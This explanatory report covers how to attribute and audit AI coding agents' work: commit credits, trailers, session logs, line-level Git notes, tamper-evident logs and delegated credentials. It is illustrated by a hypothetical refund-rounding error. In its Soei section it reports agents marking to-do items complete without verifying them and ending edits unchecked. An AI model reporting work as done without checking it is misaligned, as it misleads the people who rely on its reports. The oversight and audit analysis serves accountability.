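A label on a whole pull request doesn't show who made each commit. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined 3,940 merged pull requests from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Only 54% of them had an agent's login or marker on every commit. The commits without one could be corrections by people, or agents' work that nobody marked. If Ruth's pull request were labeled "Generated with Claude Code", the auditor would still need to find out whether a colleague had added the rounding by hand.

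### What the credits leave out

The usual credit identifies only a product or model. If all four of Ruth's workers used Claude Opus 5.5, their commits would have identical co-author lines, so the auditor couldn't use those lines to tell which worker wrote the rounding.

A team can fix this by changing the credit text, for instance by giving each worker its own Codex profile with a credit such as "Codex refund-worker". This would make the workers searchable, but the credit would still be self-reported. A person can paste a model's name under code they wrote by hand, and an accurate credit can become misleading if a developer rewrites the code but keeps the old message.

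Missing credits are probably more common than false ones. Some are missing because developers turned them off. The change affects only new commits, so a project's history can contain a year of credits followed by none, even though agents were still working on it. If the team made the change in the project's shared settings file, Git's history of that file will show when, but a change in Ruth's personal settings would leave no such trace.

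Other gaps appear when developers control credits by instructing the agent instead of changing a setting. PHP Boy Scout's *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit* (2026) describes a developer who wrote an instruction in bold telling the agent not to credit itself, and still had to repeat it in new sessions. In such a project, whether a commit has a credit may depend on whether the agent followed the instruction in that session.

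An auditor can't assume that a person wrote a commit just because it credits no agent. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The commits had no agent credit, and the available evidence was not enough to determine who was right.

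Credits can also disappear when a developer tidies the history. An ordinary rebase, which moves commits onto a newer version of the main line, keeps each commit's message. But a developer who combines commits during a rebase can discard some of the messages, and a squash merge replaces them all with one. Morrison (2026), in *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, warns that if the merge tool fails to copy the trailers across, the credits vanish silently. Even if the tool does copy them, the combined commit would list the contributors without linking the rounding to any one of them.

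### How two agents dropped out of a study

These differences between tools have already limited research. AIDev is a large public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2026) used it in *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* to study how advanced agents' Python code was. To exclude code that people had written, they kept only commits with an agent as the author.

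This worked for Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Claude Code and Codex credit their contributions to the human developer, so Temkulkiat and colleagues couldn't tell which commits those agents had made and left them out. This may have excluded a large share of agent work. In the selection of popular AIDev projects that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used, Codex and Claude Code accounted for 2,964 of 6,774 merged agent pull requests, or 44%.

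Claude Code's commits often credited the agent in the commit message rather than the author field. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched both, and could identify an average of 57% of the commits in each Claude Code pull request as the agent's. Codex's commits had almost no credits in either place, so they left Codex out of their commit analysis. Codex's newer co-author line makes only later commits easier to find.

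Unmarked agent work can also distort comparisons between people and agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that people opened 38% of the pull requests that fixed Codex's merged work, a higher share than for any other agent with more than a handful of fixes. But they count unmarked agent pull requests as human and warn that this could inflate the human share. Ruth's company would also count unmarked agent work as human if it relied on commit credits to compare human and agent defect rates.

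### A proposal for three separate trailers

Morrison's document is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is an individual proposal, not a standard, and it expires in February 2027 unless Morrison updates it. Instead of calling everyone an author, it gives each kind of participant a different trailer:

| Trailer | Who or what it identifies | Can it sign? | Number per commit |
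|---|---|---|---|
| `Acted-By` | A person or organisation | Yes, with its own key | One, or several after a squash |
| `Executed-By` | A bot with delegated authority | Yes, with a limited key | At most one |
| `Drafted-With` | An AI model or tool | No | Any number |

The refund worker's commit could have `Acted-By: ~ruth`, `Executed-By: ~refund-worker.bot` and a `Drafted-With` line for the model. Software that follows the draft would look up each name and reject the commit if a model appeared in the `Acted-By` line. The commit is more informative than either of those shown earlier because it identifies the particular worker as well as the person and the model. A squash merge would lose some of this information, because the combined commit could have only one `Executed-By` line for Ruth's four workers.

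Ruth can also add a signature. An ordinary Git signature covers the whole commit, including its message and its link to the previous commit, so a rebase invalidates it. Morrison's signature covers only the tree hash, a code that Git computes from the project's files. If Ruth rewords the message or moves the commit without changing any file, the hash stays the same, so the signature remains valid.

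The signature survives a rebase only if the project's files come out identical, although Morrison presents it as one that survives rebasing. Git's tree covers the entire project, not just the files Ruth changed. Suppose she signs the commit on Wednesday and rebases it on Thursday to pick up her colleagues' work. The tree now includes their changes, so its hash is different and her signature fails, even though nobody touched the refund code. Developers often rebase to pick up other people's changes. A squash merge causes similar trouble, because the combined commit contains the final version of the files, while signatures on earlier commits cover earlier versions.

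The signature doesn't cover the trailers either. Somebody could rewrite the commit to change `refund-worker` to `checkout-worker`, and Ruth's signature would still be valid because the files would be the same. Morrison argues that a signature at least makes a false `Drafted-With` claim attributable to the signer, but this holds only if nobody edited the line after signing. An optional trailer would help by tying the signature to one commit in a public log, but Morrison leaves the design of that log to a future document.

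According to the draft, a valid signature proves that the holder of Ruth's key signed those files, but not that she wrote or reviewed them, or that the agent was acting within its authority. Morrison forbids software that follows the draft from labelling a signed commit in a way that implies review. The draft also can't stop a developer from leaving out `Drafted-With` to hide the use of AI.

### Should a commit credit an agent at all?

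PHP Boy Scout's developer thinks a commit should name only the person who takes full responsibility for the code. The developer compares a commit to a film's contract, which only the people who are liable sign, and documentation to the film's credits, which list everyone who contributed. The developer is happy to list a model in documentation, specifications and reports. The aim is to keep people accountable, not to hide the use of AI, and outside contributors to the developer's public projects may still credit AI in their own commits.

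The point about responsibility is sound. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that agents' terms of service consistently make the human user legally responsible for the generated code. Adding Claude as a co-author doesn't change that, and the word "co-author" could mislead readers into thinking Claude shares the responsibility.

*Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that developers who let Claude Code make the commit probably want it to summarise changes they didn't come up with, and that Claude should be the author in such cases. This would make `git blame` more accurate for Ruth's refund code. But if the agent's name replaced hers, the commit would no longer show who was accountable for the code.

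The two views conflict only if one field has to record both authorship and responsibility. Morrison's trailers record them separately, and Gas Town similarly puts the worker's name beside the owner's email address. PHP Boy Scout's developer found a comparable solution for documentation after a user reported that a tool was listing the model, instead of a person, as a page's author. The corrected tool lists the human authors first and the model after them.

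Keeping AI credits only in the documentation would make an audit harder. A specification might record that an agent helped plan the euro payments, but it wouldn't show which commits an agent wrote. If the company discovered that one model version often made rounding errors, it couldn't search for that version's other commits. A neutral trailer would keep this information without calling the agent an author, and Ruth's name could stay in the field for the person responsible.

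## Session identifiers and the records they point to

Even if the commit with the faulty rounding accurately credited both `refund-worker` and Claude Opus 5.5, the engineer investigating Ruth's refunds still wouldn't know whether the orchestrator had told the worker to round each ticket or the worker had decided to. To find out, she needs the transcript of the run that produced the commit. The worker's name doesn't identify that run, because tools like Gas Town keep one name across many short sessions. If `refund-worker` ran 30 times that week, she would have 30 transcripts to search. A session identifier in the commit would lead her to the right one, provided somebody kept the transcript and she has permission to read it.

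### From a Copilot commit to its log

In March 2026, GitHub began adding the `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer to commits by Copilot's cloud agent. If Ruth had given the refund task to that agent, the auditor could trace the error as follows:

1. Run `git blame` on the faulty line to find the commit.
2. Open the full commit message and follow the link in the trailer.
3. Read Ruth's instructions in the session log.
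4. Find the edit that introduced the rounding, and look at what the agent read beforehand and what it ran afterwards.

According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, a user can send the agent further instructions while it works, and the agent acts on them after finishing its current tool call. If Ruth typed "round each ticket to the nearest cent" halfway through, the auditor would find the reason for the rounding in the log but not in the task description.

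The log also contains Copilot's reasoning and the tools it used to explore the code, change it and check the result. The reasoning is text that the model wrote, so the auditor should give more weight to the commands and their output. For example, test output is better evidence that the tests passed than the agent's statement that they did.

Copilot's commits carry a signature, and GitHub displays them as "Verified". The signature protects the commit message's link to the session log, but not the log itself. The auditor has to trust GitHub to protect the log. GitHub lets users archive the cloud agent's sessions but not delete them.

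If a squash merge drops the trailer, the auditor can still use the pull request. GitHub has a command that finds the session from the pull request's number:

```
gh agent-task view --repo example/tickets 123 --log
```

### Git AI's record of each line

The trailer connects a session to a whole commit. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, connects sessions to individual lines, which is more useful when several agents contribute to one commit. It works with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Copilot and other agents, and is now part of OpenAI, according to Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production*.

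Git AI builds its record in four steps:

1. After an agent edits a file or runs a shell command, the agent's software automatically runs `git ai checkpoint`.
2. Git AI compares the files with the previous checkpoint and marks the new lines as the agent's. If Ruth edits a file between agent runs, Git AI marks her lines as human.
3. When someone commits the code, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a Git note, which is text that Git stores alongside a commit without altering it.
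4. The note lists the lines that each session wrote in each file. It also gives each session's agent, model and human author, and a link to the transcript.

Suppose the refund worker wrote its code in one session and made the reviewer's correction in another, and Ruth's team then squashed everything into one commit. The note on the combined commit might include:

```
src/refunds.py
    session_1  1-40,44-60
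    session_2  41-43
```

If the rounding is on line 42, it came from the correction. Naming the agent on the squashed commit couldn't have shown this, because the same worker and the same model wrote both parts.

According to Git AI's *Changelog*, later versions link each line to the exact tool call that produced it, because a link to a long session was too imprecise to be useful. If an agent runs a command that generates a file, Git AI credits the file to that session and command. For Claude Code, it also links each sub-agent's transcript to the session that started the sub-agent. The auditor could therefore go from line 42 to the worker's edit, and then to the orchestrator's session.

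#### How the record survives a rebase

Git attaches a note to a commit's hash, a code that Git computes from the commit's contents. A rebase creates new commits with new hashes, so the notes would normally stay behind on the old ones. Git AI runs in the background, detects the operation and writes new notes, usually within a tenth of a second. What it writes depends on the operation:

| Operation | What Git AI does |
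|---|---|
| Rebase | Copies the credits for the lines in the final version of the change |
| Squash merge | Combines the credits from all the commits into one note |
| Cherry-pick, which copies a commit to another branch | Copies the credits for the lines it inserts |
| Amend, which replaces the latest commit | Combines the old credits with those for the new edits |

This is hard to do reliably. According to the changelog, squash merges, rebases and pull requests from forks (separate copies of a project) caused some teams to lose notes or get wrong ones. Some rebases put notes on unrelated merge commits. Git AI's developers fixed these faults and later rewrote this part of the program, which they now test with random sequences of operations. An auditor who relies on an old note should check which version of Git AI wrote it. The documentation also lists three Git commands that the tool doesn't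 fully handle, including one for renaming files.

Records can also be lost in projects that receive about 1,000 commits an hour, because developers' computers try to update the same set of notes at the same time and some updates fail. Anthropic's peak of about 30,000 merged changes in a day averages 1,250 an hour, so a company working at that rate would already have this problem. Git AI offers a separate database for such projects.

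The auditor also has to know that the notes exist. *git-memento*, a page about another tool that stores session records in notes, explains that a normal `git clone` doesn't download them. If she makes a fresh copy of the ticket company's code and finds no notes, she may need to fetch them separately.

#### When a line has no agent credit

Git AI relies on each agent's software to report its edits rather than inferring which code came from an AI model, so it misses edits when the form of the report changes. Copilot's command-line tool, the Codex desktop app and Cursor all changed how they named their editing tools, and each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI was updated. Another bug credited lines between two AI edits to a human instead of the agent. The lack of an agent credit on a line, like the lack of one on a commit, therefore doesn't prove that a human wrote it.

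Cursor's draft format, *Agent Trace* (2026), might make such breakages rarer. It links code to the model and conversation that produced it, in a form that any vendor could use. It would help only if vendors adopted it and kept to it.

### Fields in OpenTelemetry

A company that builds its own agents may keep their records in a monitoring system instead of in Git. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for these records, which describe a program's work as a series of timed operations. Its conventions for generative AI include these fields:

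| Field | What it identifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | The agent, by a readable name | `refund-worker` |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | The agent, by a unique identifier | `agent_7f3a` |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | One conversation or session | `conv_c91e` |

Only the conversation field leads to a particular run, and none of the three fields identifies a commit. Khan and Kumar K S (2026) similarly argue in *Soei* that the conventions, and the dashboards that display such records, show what a model did but not which part of the project changed or whether the work is finished. The ticket company could connect the records by writing the conversation identifier into each commit message.

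### What 45 real sessions contained

Soei is a design for a log that keeps an agent's claims about its work separate from the evidence for them. Khan and Kumar K S, who work at Intel, built a prototype and ran it on every transcript from Copilot's agent mode in VS Code on Khan's workstation. The 45 sessions date from April to October 2026 and include 20,577 tool calls. The work was real, mostly hardware testing, web portals and internal tools. Khan and Kumar K S divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and 893 of them changed code.

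#### Which sessions built on each other

An auditor often needs more than one session. If the refund worker copied its rounding from a file that another agent wrote, the mistake began in that agent's session. An auditor can look for related sessions by time, treating a session as a continuation if it starts within ten minutes of another ending. Khan and Kumar K S compared this rule with one based on files, which linked two sessions if the second read a file that the first had been the last to change.

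The files linked 24 pairs of sessions. The ten-minute rule picked out seven pairs, six of which were among the 24, but it missed the other 18. The median gap between one session changing a file and another reading it was 8.8 days, and only 4.5% of the gaps were ten minutes or less.

Khan and Kumar K S write that their file method found all 24 pairs, which is true by definition because the method produced those pairs. It may have missed some real links and included some trivial ones, such as two sessions that used the same settings file for unrelated jobs. It also identified files by location instead of content, so an edit outside the recorded sessions could create a false link. The gaps are still so long that ten minutes is clearly the wrong window. Ruth's auditor should start with the files the refund worker read and look for the sessions that last changed them.

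#### How often the agent checked its work

Khan and Kumar K S estimate that 23.4% of the code-editing episodes ended without any check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Checks included running the changed program, opening the page in a browser and compiling the code. Only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests, so a team that looked only for test results would miss most of the checking these agents did.

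The estimate depends on a set of rules for recognising checks. The first version of the rules put the unchecked share at 42.1%, partly because it ignored test scripts with unusual names. The fourth put it at 25.1%. Khan then examined 30 episodes that the rules called unchecked and 30 that they called checked, and agreed with 25 and 29 of them. The corrected estimate is

0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 ≈ 0.234

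The first term is the share of episodes that the rules correctly called unchecked. The second adds the unchecked episodes that the rules missed. Khan did these audits without an independent judge. The interval is wide because the samples were small.

The agents also kept to-do lists. They marked 322 items complete after editing files, and 186 of these (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the completion mark. This figure is higher than the 23.4% partly because the test is stricter. An agent that ticks off three items and then runs the program once has checked its work by the end of the episode, but all three items count as unproven. The figure is also less reliable, because Khan and Kumar K S did not correct it for errors in their rules.

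Both figures could be too high, because a person may have tested the code outside the agent's session. They could also be too low, because the prototype recorded that a check ran but not whether it passed. If the refund worker ran its tests, saw them fail and stopped, the prototype would count the work as checked. Even a passing check doesn't prove that the code is right. A test that expects each ticket to be rounded separately would pass on Ruth's faulty code.

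The sessions all came from one developer using one product, so the rates at Ruth's company could be very different. Khan and Kumar K S cite one outside comparison, a study called AgentLens, which found missing checks, blind retries or repeated breakages in 10.7% of successful runs on a coding benchmark.

The transcripts also show why a log should record results as well as requests. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 never succeeded. If a log recorded only the requests, about one in 90 of the edits it listed would never have happened.

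#### A log that reveals changes

The prototype writes each event to a hash-chained log. For the *i*th event *eᵢ*, it computes

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*)

Here *H* is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any data into a short code, and ‖ joins the two items. Changing one event therefore makes every later code wrong.

The log for all 45 sessions had 42,398 events and took up 15.2 MB, about a fifth the size of the raw transcripts. Checking the whole chain took a third of a second on a laptop. Khan and Kumar K S tested the check by changing one event in the middle of the chain so that a successful action appeared to have failed, and the check detected the change.

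The test shows that the chain detects a simple edit. Somebody who could rewrite the entire file could also recompute every later code, and the chain would look intact. To prevent this, the company could regularly send the latest code to a place that the agents and their users can't change. It could also sign the log, which is the strongest protection on Nian and colleagues' scale.

A bigger limitation for Ruth's auditor is that the log leaves out the text of prompts, messages and commands. It can show that the refund worker edited a file on Wednesday and ran no check afterwards, but she still needs the transcript to see what the orchestrator told the worker about rounding.

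### Keeping transcripts without exposing secrets

Khan and Kumar K S had good reason to leave out the text: 1,326 records, in 16 of the 45 sessions, contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys. Some may be false alarms, because the search included patterns as loose as a password setting. But 208 matches had the exact format of an access token, and these came from five different tokens. Only 44 of the 1,326 records were prompts typed by a person; the rest were the agents' messages and the commands they ran. An agent that sees a password once may repeat it many times, so asking developers not to type passwords into prompts won't keep them out of the transcripts.

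A company could remove secrets from a transcript before saving it. VS Code does this before uploading a session to GitHub, but its *Save, sync, and query session history* warns that the filter may miss some. The safest response to a leaked key is to replace it, because deleting the transcript doesn't help if someone has already copied the key.

#### Who can read them

The auditor's access depends on where the agent ran. Anyone with access to the repository can read the sessions of Copilot's cloud agent. A session on Ruth's own computer is private unless she shares it, and she can delete it. In a dispute about her instructions, she would therefore control the main evidence. Git AI's platform for teams likewise lets only a transcript's creator read the raw text.

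Uploading a local session doesn't change this. VS Code leaves uploading off by default, while GitHub's command-line agent uploads sessions unless the user opts out. In either case, the session remains tied to Ruth's account. A company can allow uploads for all its staff, but according to VS Code's documentation, this doesn't give administrators access to the sessions.

Since July 2026, large customers have also been able to send prompts, responses and tool calls from VS Code and other editors to their own monitoring system, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). With this turned on, the auditor could read the refund worker's instructions without asking Ruth. The company could also read everything else Ruth types to the agent, so it should tell staff about the streaming and limit who can search the records.

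#### How long and how complete

Half of the links between sessions went back more than 8.8 days, and an auditor may start work long after the later session, which suggests that transcripts should last for weeks at least. Khan and Kumar K S found that some monitoring tools look back only 24 hours, while 19 of the 45 sessions lasted more than a day and one lasted about 43 days. According to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026), GitHub's page for companies has a similar window, showing all the cloud agent's sessions from the last 24 hours. Ruth's change went live on a Thursday and the company noticed the error on Monday, so the auditor would need the link in the commit rather than this page.

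Khan and Kumar K S found that some existing tools also limit transcripts to 2 MiB, and six of the 45 transcripts were larger than that. They write in their abstract that 48.1% of all the data lies beyond this limit, but in their results section 48.1% is the share held by those six transcripts in total. If the results section is right, a tool that kept the first 2 MiB of each transcript would still lose about 32% of the data, all of it from the longest sessions.

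The record of even a short session may be incomplete. VS Code's *Query session history with chronicle* describes a June 2026 version in which the editor's searchable history kept only 1,000 characters of each user message and 5,000 of each response, so a rounding rule at the end of a long prompt would be missing. The current documentation no longer mentions these limits. It lists messages, file locations and commit numbers among the recorded items, but not command output. An auditor who wants the test results should therefore ask for a full export or the original log.

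A company could keep two records to balance these needs. A log without text, like Soei's, would be small and fairly safe to keep for years. The company could restrict access to the full transcripts more tightly and delete them sooner, except those from sessions under investigation. The two records would need to share a session identifier, so that an auditor who finds something odd in the log can request the right transcript.

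### Whether the evidence justified the change

Suppose the auditor has everything she wanted from the transcripts. She knows that the refund worker introduced the rounding while making the reviewer's correction, and that the orchestrator's instructions didn't mention rounding. She can explain where the error came from, but she doesn't yet know whether the company had good reason to accept the code.

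Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, separates three questions that records can answer:

- **Provenance:** where did this come from?
- **Traceability:** how is it related to other things, such as a task, a test or an approval?
- **Justifiability:** did the evidence available at the time support going ahead?

Only the third, the check for justifiability, can lead to a refusal. The refund code can still go live even if a complete trail shows that nobody tested it. A justifiability check would have stopped it on Thursday.

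Azarang's paper sets four conditions for justifying the release of an AI system, such as a customer service agent. First, the team must release the same files it evaluated. Second, everything else that affects the system's behaviour, including the model, instructions and tools, must also match what was evaluated. Third, the evidence must come from this version and not an earlier one. Fourth, someone entitled to approve the release must have approved this version, at the right point relative to the evidence.

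The ticket company's refund code contains no AI model, so the second condition adds little to the first. The other three apply directly. If the tests ran on Wednesday and the worker corrected the code on Thursday, the test results are for an earlier version. If Ruth approved the code before the correction, her approval is also for an earlier version. GitHub has an optional setting that would cancel her approval when the new code arrived. But it doesn't check whether Ruth approved the change before the test results came in, and Azarang found no platform or framework that compares those two times.

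These conditions cover the form of the evidence, not its quality. Even if they were met, Ruth could have approved the right version at the right time after reading only a summary, and the tests could have been poor. The conditions would have ruled out some bad reasons for accepting the refund code, but they wouldn't have guaranteed that the decision was well founded.

#### Labels and fingerprints

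Azarang also distinguishes labels from digests. A label, such as `refund-worker` or "version 7", depends on people using it consistently. A digest is a code computed from the thing it refers to, so it changes if the thing changes. A Git commit hash is a digest. A session identifier and the link in `Agent-Logs-Url` are labels, because they show where to find a transcript but not whether anyone has changed it. A tool that finished the transcript before committing could put the transcript's digest in the commit message, which would let the auditor check that she has the original.

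The same idea would help with agents' names. A digest of an agent's whole configuration would change whenever its model or instructions did, so an auditor could tell whether the agent used in March had the same set-up as the one used in June.

Azarang looked for such records in the documentation of 47 platforms for building software or running AI systems. The table shows how many keep each record by default:

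| Record | 20 software delivery platforms | 27 AI platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the released file or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Where the release came from | 0 | 11 |
| Digest of the full AI configuration | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 27 AI platforms gave most or all of the configuration a version number, but none had a digest of the full configuration by default. Anthropic's managed agents, for example, have a numbered version that covers the model, instructions, tools and skills. A version number is much better than a name alone, but any parts it doesn't cover can change without a new number. On the hosting platform Vercel, a released version can't change, but a team-wide setting can switch the model behind it.

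AI models graded the entries, and Azarang settled disagreements. A second pass, done without access to the first pass's grades, agreed on 150 of the 188 entries. The survey covers what the vendors document, which may differ from what their software does. But the finding about configuration digests looks fairly solid, since the second pass found no platform with one by default.

An identifier field is also useless if it is empty. Azarang began with a real release process that had automated tests and a rule to block bad releases. The process approved a release even though the field identifying the tested system was blank in all 14 test records. The only other identifier referred to a server slot and had the same value for two different releases. None of the process's own checks detected these problems.

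#### Whether projects have the evidence they promise

Azarang also examined 30 public projects on GitHub. Fifteen had set up attestations, which are signed statements linking a released file to the process that built it. For each project, Azarang compared what its release process was supposed to produce with what an outsider could find.

Five of the 15 had the full evidence, and two had released files but no attestations that anyone could find. Azarang couldn't reach a verdict on the other eight, seven of which had published only source code on GitHub, with no built files for attestations to describe. Azarang at first gave some projects like these a low grade, but changed the rule after an outside check because a lack of built files doesn't show that the evidence is missing.

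The built files were on separate package sites, which the study didn't cover, so the attestations may well have been there, but nothing in the GitHub records linked to them. The ticket company could have the same problem if it keeps its agents' transcripts and code on separate systems and doesn't put the session identifier in the commit.

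## Accounts and credentials for agents

A commit can credit `refund-worker` and link to a session, but the worker's own software usually writes both the credit and the link, so either can be wrong. An account with a credential, such as a secret key, gives stronger evidence. When the worker pushes code, GitHub checks the key, refuses the push if the key isn't valid, and otherwise records the account it belongs to.

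How much the recorded account tells an auditor depends on who else uses it.

### Four ways to give an agent access

| Arrangement | What GitHub records | Permissions the company can limit | Cost to run | If many agents share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own login | The developer | Some or all of the developer's | Almost nothing | They look like each other and like the developer |
| One shared bot account | The bot | One set for all agents | One account and its key | They look like each other |
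| An account for each agent | The particular agent | A separate set for each agent | An account and key per agent | The accounts lose their purpose |
| An application with short-lived tokens | The application | A separate set for each token | Software that issues tokens | They look alike on GitHub, so the company needs its own log |

An agent on Ruth's laptop will often use her login because it is already there. She can limit the damage it can do by giving it a token that works only for the `tickets` project, but GitHub will still record its pull requests, and any approvals it gives, as hers.

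A shared bot account separates the agents' work from Ruth's, which is a large gain for little effort. But all four agents would appear as the same bot. They would also have the same permissions, so if one agent needs to publish releases, the agent that fixes spelling mistakes can publish them too. OpenAI's *Access tokens*, a guide to credentials for Codex, warns that sharing one person's token across unrelated teams makes audit trails harder to interpret.

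Separate accounts give the clearest record on GitHub, and the company can suspend one agent without stopping the others. However, the upkeep grows with the number of agents. OpenAI suggests setting tokens to expire after 7 to 90 days. Twenty agents would need about 80 replacement tokens a year at 90 days, and over 1,000 at 7 days. GitHub's terms of service also allow each person only one free machine account besides a personal one, and in a paid organisation each extra account normally takes up a seat.

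The company shouldn't delete an agent's account when the agent finishes its work. GitHub reassigns a deleted user's pull requests to a placeholder called "ghost", so the auditor would lose the agent's name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving each agent identity one of four states (registered, active, suspended or retired), so that withdrawing access doesn't erase the records.

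The fourth arrangement uses a GitHub App. The company keeps the application's private key on a server, which requests a new token for each job. The token lasts an hour and can be limited to the projects and permissions the job needs. If the refund worker's token leaks, it soon stops working. This is probably the best choice for a team with many short-lived workers. But GitHub records the application's name, not the worker's, so the company needs to log which worker made each push.

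Whichever arrangement the company chooses, it also has to change the name in the agents' Git settings, or their commits will still list Ruth as the author.

### Simson Garfinkel's agent account

Simson Garfinkel, who maintains several open-source digital forensics projects, gave his coding agent its own GitHub account. Writing as simsong, in *How I’ve Solved My Agentic Identity Problem*, he explains that he wanted to distinguish his own code from code written by AI. His account is `@simsong`, and his Codex agent's is `@simsong-codex`, which has its own digital signature. They work as follows:

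1. Codex searched the code for long-standing problems and found three of the highest priority and seven of the next.
2. For each problem, Codex opens an issue, writes a fix, runs the program's self-tests and opens a pull request from its own account.
3. Copilot reviews the pull request, and Codex makes the changes Copilot recommends.
4. When the two agents agree and the tests pass, Codex marks the code as ready.
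5. Garfinkel reviews the code himself and merges it if it is good enough.

An auditor can see from GitHub that one agent proposed the change and another reviewed it before a person merged it. This arrangement requires only one extra account and suits a project with one person and one coding agent. If Ruth ran four workers through `@ruth-codex`, it would become a shared bot account, despite its more specific name.

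The separation also depends on denying the agent access to the person's login. If a laptop stores both sets of credentials, the agent may be able to push as either user.

The audit trail comes from the agent's separate login. Garfinkel presents the account as a way to make the agent "a member of the team", and the agent drew itself a robotic owl as a profile picture, but the audit trail doesn't depend on either.

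### How valid credentials can lose the instruction

Suppose the ticket company gives every part of its system a proper credential. Ruth asks for euro payments, and the request passes through these steps:

| Step | Credential that passes the check | What the next system doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth starts the orchestrator | Ruth's company login | Nothing is missing yet |
| The orchestrator starts the refund worker | The orchestrator's key | Ruth's name and the sentence she typed |
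| The refund worker calls the company's repository tool | The refund worker's key | The orchestrator's instructions |
| The repository tool pushes to GitHub | The application's token | The refund worker's name |

Each system checks the caller directly before it, then uses its own credential for the next call. Every check passes and nobody exceeds their permissions, but GitHub records only that the application pushed a commit.

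The auditor could try to work backwards through each system's log, but she would have to match events by time across several formats, and every log would still have to exist. If the orchestrator was also working for one of Ruth's colleagues that afternoon, she might not be able to tell from the times whose request led to the refund code.

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a human authorized. They consider such a call more dangerous than an unauthenticated one because it looks legitimate. The incident-response agent at Anthropic that asked another Claude instance to push a fix could have caused such a call, because the second agent had permission to write code.

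#### What has to survive each step

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call using seven fields. Three of them are specific to the call: the operation, its target and its arguments. The other four have to carry over from one step to the next:

| Field | For the refund worker's push |
|---|---|
| The chain of people, organisations and agents whose authority is involved | Ruth, the ticket company, the orchestrator and the refund worker |
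| The scope of the authority | Change the refund code on one branch, without merging it |
| Time and session | Which session it was, when the authority expires and whether the task is still open |
| Provenance | Ruth's request, the orchestrator's instructions and the review comment behind the correction |

The scope should get narrower along the way. The refund worker shouldn't be able to do more than the orchestrator, and the orchestrator shouldn't be able to do more than Ruth delegated. The state of the task matters because a token can outlast the task. If Ruth cancels the job ten minutes after the worker gets a one-hour token, the token will work for another 50 minutes unless someone revokes it. Surapani and colleagues therefore want logs to record the state of the whole chain at the time of each call, not just the final token.

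It isn't clear how common the attribution gap is. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this kind of accountability. That goes too far, because an organisation that couldn't trace actions in one environment would be excluded from the 28% even if it could trace them in all the others.

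Their examination of technical documentation is more convincing. One set-up they looked at connects agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and controls access with OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. The access token doesn't identify the human sponsor. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, each call can be traced to the role under which the agent runs, but not to the person. In either case, the company could add Ruth's name to its own logs, but it would have to build that link itself.

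### Tokens that name both Ruth and the worker

RFC 8693, an OAuth standard published in 2020, has a way to put the person and the agent in the same token. The refund worker sends the company's authorization server one token that represents Ruth and another that represents itself. If the server's rules allow the worker to act for Ruth, it returns a new signed token, which might include:

```
{
  "sub": "ruth",
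  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-worker",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  },
  "aud": "repository-tool",
  "scope": "tickets:push"
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the person the agents represent. The outer `act`, short for actor, identifies the agent using the token now, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. The `aud` (audience) field identifies the system that should accept the token. The worker can't swap Ruth's name for a colleague's, because that would invalidate the server's signature.

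The standard's term for this is delegation. It also allows impersonation, where the token identifies only Ruth and the receiving system can't detect that an agent is involved. The actor field is optional, so a company can follow the standard and still omit the agent's name. Under the standard, receiving systems must also ignore earlier actors when they decide whether to allow a request. The auditor still needs those names, so the repository tool should log the whole token contents rather than only the fields it used.

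This token doesn't contain Ruth's instruction. Surapani and colleagues point to a later standard, Rich Authorization Requests, that can add structured details about a token's purpose. The ticket company could use it to include a task identifier and a digest of the instructions, which would let an auditor find the original text and check that nobody had changed it. There is no shared vocabulary for describing an agent's task, so a tool at another company might not be able to interpret these details. This is much less of a problem inside one company.

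### Tokens that can only get narrower

With token exchange, an agent has to go back to the server for each new token. Some formats let an agent make a weaker copy of its token without contacting the server. *Agent Identity in Codex CLI* explains how this works in one such format, Biscuit. In Ruth's case it could go like this:

1. The company's server creates a token with Ruth's name and the permissions for her task, and signs it with a secret key.
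2. The orchestrator adds a block that limits the token to the refund code, then gives the result to the refund worker.
3. The refund worker adds a block that allows only reading, and gives the result to a testing tool.
4. The system that receives a request checks the signatures with the server's public key, then checks that the request satisfies every block.

If *P₀* is the set of actions the original token allows, and *Rᵢ* is the set that the *i*th added block allows, the final token allows

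*Pₙ* = *P₀* ∩ *R₁* ∩ … ∩ *Rₙ*

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. Each new block can therefore remove permissions but never add any. The testing tool can't recover write access by deleting the last block, because that would invalidate the signatures.

*Agent Identity in Codex CLI* overstates what the chain proves about identity when it describes each agent as adding its own attestation. The added blocks use temporary keys, so a valid block shows that somebody who held the token added a restriction, but not that the orchestrator did. To prove that it added the restriction, the orchestrator would also have to sign with a key the company had registered to it.

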